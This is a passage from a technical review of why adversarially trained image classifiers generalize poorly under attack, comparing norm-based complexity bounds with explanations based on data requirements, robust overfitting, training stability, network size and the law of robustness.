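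The weight-decay results would also be harder to interpret, because weight decay can shrink the raw weights in a normalized layer without changing the function the network computes. Each training step then changes the smaller weights proportionally more, so weight decay can affect generalization by changing the effective learning rate. Weight decay could therefore reduce both the norm product and the gap even if the norms had no direct effect on the gap.

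Task difficulty is another possible common cause. Bartlett and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on random labels have larger spectral complexity relative to their margins, and Xiao and colleagues describe their results as continuing this pattern. Perturbed images are harder to fit than clean ones, just as CIFAR-100 is harder to fit than MNIST. A difficult task may require larger weights and may also lead to more errors on new images for reasons unrelated to the weights. The norms would then be a good indicator of difficulty, but reducing them would not necessarily remove the errors.

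One could separate these explanations by comparing networks that have different norms but face equally difficult tasks and fit the perturbed training images equally well. The norms should be those of the function the network computes. If the robust gap still increased with the norms, task difficulty could not be the whole explanation. Each experiment so far meets only some of these conditions.

Research on ordinary learning gives further reason for caution. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 generalization measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It checked whether each measure ranked networks in the same order as their generalization error in every setting, not only on average. Over about 1.6 million ranking evaluations, no measure held up in all settings. On SVHN alone, some were reliable in 90% of the settings.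 The study also found that averaging had hidden serious failures in earlier comparisons, and that a measure can fail when the training set size changes.

The VGG results show why averages can mislead. The norm-based measures correctly order standard and adversarial training, and training with and without weight decay. But they predict a huge increase with depth that does not appear in the measured gaps, and they get some comparisons between datasets wrong. An average over these tests would probably look respectable, but it wouldn't help someone choose between VGG-11 and VGG-19.

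*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, adds that a measure that captures the causes of good performance should change little after modest changes to a network's size, optimizer or stopping point, because the performance of deep networks usually changes little too. It also recommends that measures be invariant to weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged. The spectral bounds partly meet this recommendation, because moving a constant factor from one ReLU layer to another does not affect them. A raw norm product does not meet it for a network with batch normalization, since the product can change when the function does not.

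### Large global norms and low local sensitivity

The adversarially trained VGG-19 has larger norms than the standard one, which is puzzling at first sight. Adversarial training is meant to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and the product of spectral norms is an upper bound on that sensitivity. The training does work near the training images. The attack changes the standard network's prediction on all of them, but changes the adversarially trained network's prediction on only 0.02%.

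This happens because the product of norms is only an upper limit on how much the network can stretch an input. A network reaches that limit when the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Take two linear networks, each with two layers that leave the second coordinate unchanged. In the first network, both layers multiply the first coordinate by 3. The product of spectral norms is 9, and the network stretches some inputs by a factor of 9. In the second, one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the next multiplies it by 0.1. The product of spectral norms is 10, but the output is the same as the input. The second network therefore has a larger norm product but is nine times less sensitive.

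Such differences can be even larger in deep ReLU networks, because different units are active for different images. Adversarial training penalizes changes in the loss near the training images. It does not directly limit how the network behaves elsewhere, or how much individual layers stretch directions that have no effect on the output of later layers. Global norms can therefore rise while the network becomes more stable near the training images.

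A network might be stable near training images and unstable near test images, as the robust gap shows. A complexity measure based on the product of norms can't detect this difference, because the product is the same for both sets of images. Measures based on local sensitivity could, but a network that fits the training images under attack already has low sensitivity there, so from that alone we would expect it to generalize well.

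### A bound based on the increase in loss

A more recent result starts from the damage an attacker can do instead of the size of the network. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, defines a rate Δ(x), the largest amount by which an attacker can raise the loss at an input x. The robust loss is the ordinary loss plus this rate. Since the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, the adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexities can differ by at most the complexity of the class of rates. That in turn is no more than the largest average rate that any network in the class has on the training set:

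|R_S(H̃) − R_S(H)| ≤ sup (1/n) Σ Δ(x_i)

For a ReLU network under an ℓ2 attack, with a loss that changes no faster than the outputs, the right-hand side is at most ε∏‖W_i‖. This expression has no separate factor for depth, width or input dimension, and none comparing different norms of the same matrix.

As a tradeoff, the general bound doesn't shrink as n grows. Chu recovers the usual factor of 1/√n for a linear classifier, where the rate is the same for every image, but the argument doesn't give that factor for deep networks, where the rates vary between images.

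The bound is informative when no network in the class is very vulnerable. If no attack could raise any network's average training loss by more than 0.05, the two complexities would differ by at most 0.05, however wide and deep the networks were. But the classes in the earlier theorems are defined by norm limits, and a class large enough to contain the adversarially trained VGG-19 will normally also contain very vulnerable networks. The attack raises the standard VGG-19's training error from 0 to 100%. If the class contains that network and each error counts as a loss of 1, the bound is 1, its largest possible value.

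Chu also derives a generalization bound that has no explicit dependence on width or depth. It assumes that the true distribution lies within a certain distance of the training sample, measured by how far the data would have to move to turn one into the other. In high dimensions, this distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training images and d is the input dimension. With d = 3,072, halving it would take 2^3,072 (about 10^925) times as many images. The bound therefore replaces an explicit dependence on network size with a much worse dependence on the input dimension.

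In a classification experiment on real data, Chu found that the difference between the adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexities did not grow sharply with depth, width or data dimension. In the 2018 MNIST experiment of Yin and colleagues, by contrast, the robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels, but enlarging the images also made the attack stronger relative to their brightness. Chu's experiment compares complexities, and a small difference between them does not imply a small robust generalization gap for a particular trained network.

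## Other explanations of the gap, and what they add to the norm-based account

Attacking the adversarially trained VGG-19 more than doubled its generalization gap without changing its weights, so norms alone can't explain the increase. Other explanations involve the amount of data, the length of training, jumps in the gradient and the size of the network. Most of them are consistent with the norm bounds as theorems, but they differ on whether large norms cause the gap.

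### A Gaussian model in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples ordinary and robust learning need on data from a fully specified distribution. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each image is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every pixel. The vector θ has length √d, where d is the number of pixels, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The two classes form overlapping clouds centred on θ and −θ.

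If s is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning, because the linear classifier with weights w = yx gets at most 1% of new images wrong. Under an ℓ∞ attack, averaging yx over n examples gives an equally good robust classifier once n is of order ε²√d, for ε up to 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples when s is of order d^(1/4).

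The √d follows from the linear formula for the robust margin. The average margin on a new image is about d, and the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁. With n examples, the noise left in w contributes up to about 0.8 · sd/√n to ‖w‖₁. For the attack to remove only a fraction of the margin, n must be at least of order ε²s², or equivalently ε²√d.

For example, let d = 3,072 and s = 4.8, and let θ have normally distributed entries. A classifier learned from one example gets about 1% of clean images wrong, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raises its error to about 48%. With five examples, the error under the same attack is about 0.5%.

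The one-example classifier gets its training image right even under attack, so its clean gap is 1 point and its robust gap is 48. The norm-based bound, which in the linear case is about ‖w‖₂B/(γ√n), only rises from 1.0 without an attack to 1.1 with B̃ in place of B and the robust margin in place of γ. The bound depends only on training margins, and the attack removes only 4% of the margin on the training image but 98% of the average margin on new images. A 1/√n rule would also predict that five examples reduce the 48-point gap to 21 points, but the gap almost disappears.

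The proof of the lower bound draws θ at random and gives the learner n examples from which to infer it. Given those examples, new images with label +1 follow a Gaussian centred on a vector z, and those with label −1 follow the same Gaussian centred on −z. With few examples, every entry of z is small. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from the positive images and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time. Because the same two perturbations work against every learning method, they are also a simple example of attacks that transfer between models.

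The lower bound describes growth with dimension and can be weak at a given size. For the numbers above, it is practically zero, so it doesn't rule out a method that does better than averaging.

The number of extra examples that robust learning needs also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is +1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern whose pixels flip at random. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust. But replacing each pixel with its sign undoes any attack with ε below 1, and one example is then enough. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, and found that robust learning needed significantly fewer examples. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

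Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching it on clean images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

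### Robust overfitting and the timing of the gap

Norms and data requirements say little about when in training the gap appears. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust test error throughout training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They found the same pattern on four datasets. The errors below are percentages:

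| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

With early stopping, plain PGD training performs about as well as newer methods. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy. TRADES also overfits, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. But overfitting explains only part of the robust gap, since early stopping lowers test error on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points and the gap in the 2018 figures was 49 points.

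A norm-based bound would predict this pattern only if its complexity term grew faster than training error fell. The norm product divided by the robust margin should therefore rise sharply soon after epoch 100. No one seems to have measured this ratio directly over a full run of adversarial training, although Rice and colleagues released training logs and some trained networks.

The closest evidence comes from *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), which tracks the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change with its input, in small networks with two and four layers. The constant rises throughout training, while certified accuracy (the share of images that provably withstand the attack) first rises and then falls. The paper suggests only that the larger constant may be responsible for the fall. Since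 the constant was already rising while certified accuracy improved, its rise alone can't predict when certified accuracy will start to fall.

Experiments with weight decay give mixed support. In the tests by Rice and colleagues, the best ℓ2 penalty left a final robust error of 55.2%, against 46.4% at the best checkpoint. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, had more success by adjusting the penalty at every step to keep the weight-decay term in fixed proportion to the gradient of the loss. Compared with the best fixed penalty on CIFAR-10, this reduced the overall weight norm from 35.58 to 7.11, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.19% to 50.03%, and also improved clean accuracy. On SVHN, however, a 19-fold reduction in the norm came with a gain of only 3 points in robust accuracy. Both architectures normally use batch normalization,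 which makes raw weight norms a poor guide.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) takes the opposite view. In its experiments, robust networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of ordinary networks, and it concludes that sensitivity near the data matters instead. That conclusion doesn't explain why test error starts to rise.

Network size does not cause robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found robust overfitting at every width they tried. Widening networks that were already large nevertheless lowered robust test error, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. A bound with an explicit factor of √m predicts the opposite effect of width unless the norms fall enough to compensate.

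### Stability and the jumps in the gradient

Stability analysis takes training time into account directly. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained network's loss on any input. A stable algorithm has a small expected generalization gap.

Suppose stochastic gradient descent runs for T steps of size α on two training sets of n examples that differ in one example. Let G be the maximum gradient length. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and α is small enough, a step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart. Only a step on the differing example can do so, by at most 2αG, and each random step uses that example with probability 1/n. After T steps, the expected distance between the weights is at most 2αGT/n. Multiplying this by G gives a bound on the gap, which shrinks as n grows.

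Under attack, the gradient depends on the worst-case image, which can switch abruptly after a tiny change in the weights. The gradient then jumps, by at most some amount η. Two runs that differ slightly can now move apart on shared examples as well, by up to αη at each step. The bound on the gap becomes

αGT · (2G/n + η)

The term with η doesn't shrink with more data. If the gradient changes smoothly with the image, η is at most proportional to ε, so the term disappears when there is no attack. For n = 50,000, it is larger than the other term once the gradient can jump by more than 0.004% of its maximum length.

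Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) and Xiao and colleagues (2022–2024) developed analyses of this kind. Xiao and colleagues cite this work in their journal article as evidence that the robust loss generalizes badly because it is not smooth. This account explains why the gap could grow with both ε and training time, even for networks with similar norms.

The timing of robust overfitting is harder to reconcile with the formula. The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes. In a 200-epoch run whose learning rate falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, as in the VGG experiments, the second half of training adds 5.5% to this sum. Yet on CIFAR-10, robust test error fell sharply and then rose by 8 points in the same period. Deep networks also violate the convexity assumption, and it is unlikely that every jump pushes the two runs apart, as the derivation requires. The formula shows how an attack could make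 training unstable, but not that the instability is large enough to explain the gap.

### Networks too small to generalize robustly

Another explanation is that networks of practical size can represent a robust fit to the training images but not a classifier that is robust on new ones. For two well-separated classes, Li, Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that a ReLU network of moderate size can fit all the perturbed training data. They also proved that, for some distributions, low robust error on new data requires a number of parameters exponential in d, even if a linear classifier separates the clean classes. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, a number exponential in k is enough.

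Fitting the training set is easier because the network only has to give the right answer in n small balls around the training images. To be robust on new data, it has to give the right answer around nearly every possible image, and the boundary between two classes can have exponentially many bends in high dimensions. The theorem is about worst-case distributions, so it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 needs such a network.

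Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, are more optimistic. They construct infinitely many large networks that fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and also have good robust test performance, if the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the attack is not too strong. The size required depends on how smooth the target function is. They still describe some robust generalization gap as "inevitable". Since the proof is a construction, it doesn't show that adversarial training finds these networks.

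Xiao and colleagues made the related suggestion that networks with small weights cannot fit perturbed training images. To see how much larger the norms need to be, suppose two images of opposite classes are a Euclidean distance r apart, and a network with one output must score at least γ on the first and at most −γ on the second. Its Lipschitz constant must be at least 2γ/r. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε, the nearest perturbed versions are r − 2ε apart, which raises the minimum to 2γ/(r − 2ε), an increase of 25% if r is ten times ε.

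The product of spectral norms is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, so it must meet the same requirement. Adversarial training may therefore need larger norms, as Xiao and colleagues suggest. But this argument would explain the 42-fold increase implied by the computed bounds for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 only if images of opposite classes were barely more than 2ε apart. Training probably produces larger norms than the task requires.

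### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy labels can also force a network to have a large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke proved this in 2021 as a *law of robustness*. Under certain conditions on the data, any model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels with training error below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, so a smooth fit would need a network with roughly that many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke left open how this law relates to robust generalization.

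Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for the squared loss. The first version of their paper presents this as a solution to the open problem, and a later one as a step towards it. Let v be the variance of the label noise, so that no predictor can have an expected error below v on new data. Suppose that a network with Lipschitz constant K has a clean training error of at most v − e. Moving an image by ε changes the output by at most Kε, so the robust training error is at most v − e + 2Kε√v + K²ε². Robust error on new data is at least v. Therefore

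robust gap ≥ e − 2Kε√v − K²ε²

If v = 0.25, e = 0.2 and Kε = 0.1, the robust gap is at least 0.09. This gap comes from fitting noise, and even a very smooth network has it.

Mandal and colleagues next use the usual Rademacher argument in reverse, inferring a large complexity from a large gap. They then bound the complexity from above for all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant K. For any such function, the highest and lowest outputs an attacker can cause near x are functions of x with Lipschitz constant at most K. The robust squared loss is the larger of the two corresponding losses, so its complexity is at most twice that of the ordinary loss. Together, the two bounds imply that K must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order others had found for smooth interpolation without an attack.

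Like the norm bounds, this result shows that an attack changes the complexity of the whole class very little. It is less informative about image classifiers, because with n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the predicted effect of more data is negligible.

In the first version, Mandal and colleagues also report an experiment on MNIST, taking its effective dimension to be 10. They trained 100 networks with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 images. For each network, they measured the steepest slope between any two training images, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The slope grew like n^0.16 · p^0.03. The law of Bubeck and Sellke suggests n^0.5 · p^−0.5, and the more general bound suggests n^0.1, which is closer to the measured growth.

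The experiment doesn't test robust generalization, because it used ordinary training and no adversarial attacks. The measurement may also reflect the images more than the networks. Mandal and colleagues squash every output to between −1 and 1. If a network outputs nearly −1 or 1 on all training images, its steepest slope is about 2 divided by the distance between the closest pair of images with opposite outputs. That distance shrinks as the sample grows, regardless of the number of parameters.

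Lipschitz constants have other limitations. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that normalization layers can make the constant grow exponentially with depth, even when every layer's norm is strictly controlled. Guarantees based on the constant may therefore be vacuous in the worst case. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that the constant is unsuitable for classifiers because their predictions jump at class boundaries. It instead proves a law of robustness and a Rademacher bound using class stability, which reflects how far inputs lie from a change of class. This distance is closer than the Lipschitz constant to what an attacker exploits, and dividing a margin by a global norm gives only a lower bound on the distance.

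### What extra data has done

With fixed norms and margins, the norm bounds on the gap shrink like 1/√n. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to CIFAR-10's 50,000, which would lower the bounds by a factor of 3.3. This was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping, lowering the best robust test error of a ResNet-18 from about 46.7% to 40.2%. Robust overfitting was no longer severe, though the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. The reported test errors don't show how much the gap fell.

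Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) also used extra or generated images, along with other changes to training. Xiao and colleagues report a gap of roughly 20 points for these methods. By the 1/√n rule, narrowing the gap from 49 points to 20 would take six times as much data. But lower training accuracy accounts for 16 points of that 29-point reduction, so the rule can't explain all of it.

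The top RobustBench entry used 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the original number. If the gap followed 1/√n, this increase would reduce a 49-point gap to 0.6 points. The entry's robust test accuracy of 73.7% is consistent with this, since a robust training accuracy of 74.3% would give that gap. But the theorem doesn't apply with n equal to 300 million, because the generator learned from a limited set of real images and its outputs are not independent draws from the real distribution.

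Training accuracies for the models trained on the most data would help to distinguish these explanations. If the norm-based account is right and the ratio of norms to margin stays moderate, training and test accuracy should converge as n grows. Under the stability account, a gap can remain however much data there is, unless training becomes shorter or the loss becomes smoother. If network size is the limit, the gap should close mainly because training accuracy falls, leaving high error on both the training and test sets. In the Gaussian model, enough data closes the gap without lowering training accuracy.

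A norm bound and a stability bound can both hold for the same network, so the theorems are consistent even though these predictions conflict about what would improve robust accuracy. Reducing the norms should help if they cause the gap. It would do little if there are too few data to locate a robust boundary, and it could lower robust accuracy if the network is already too limited to represent one.
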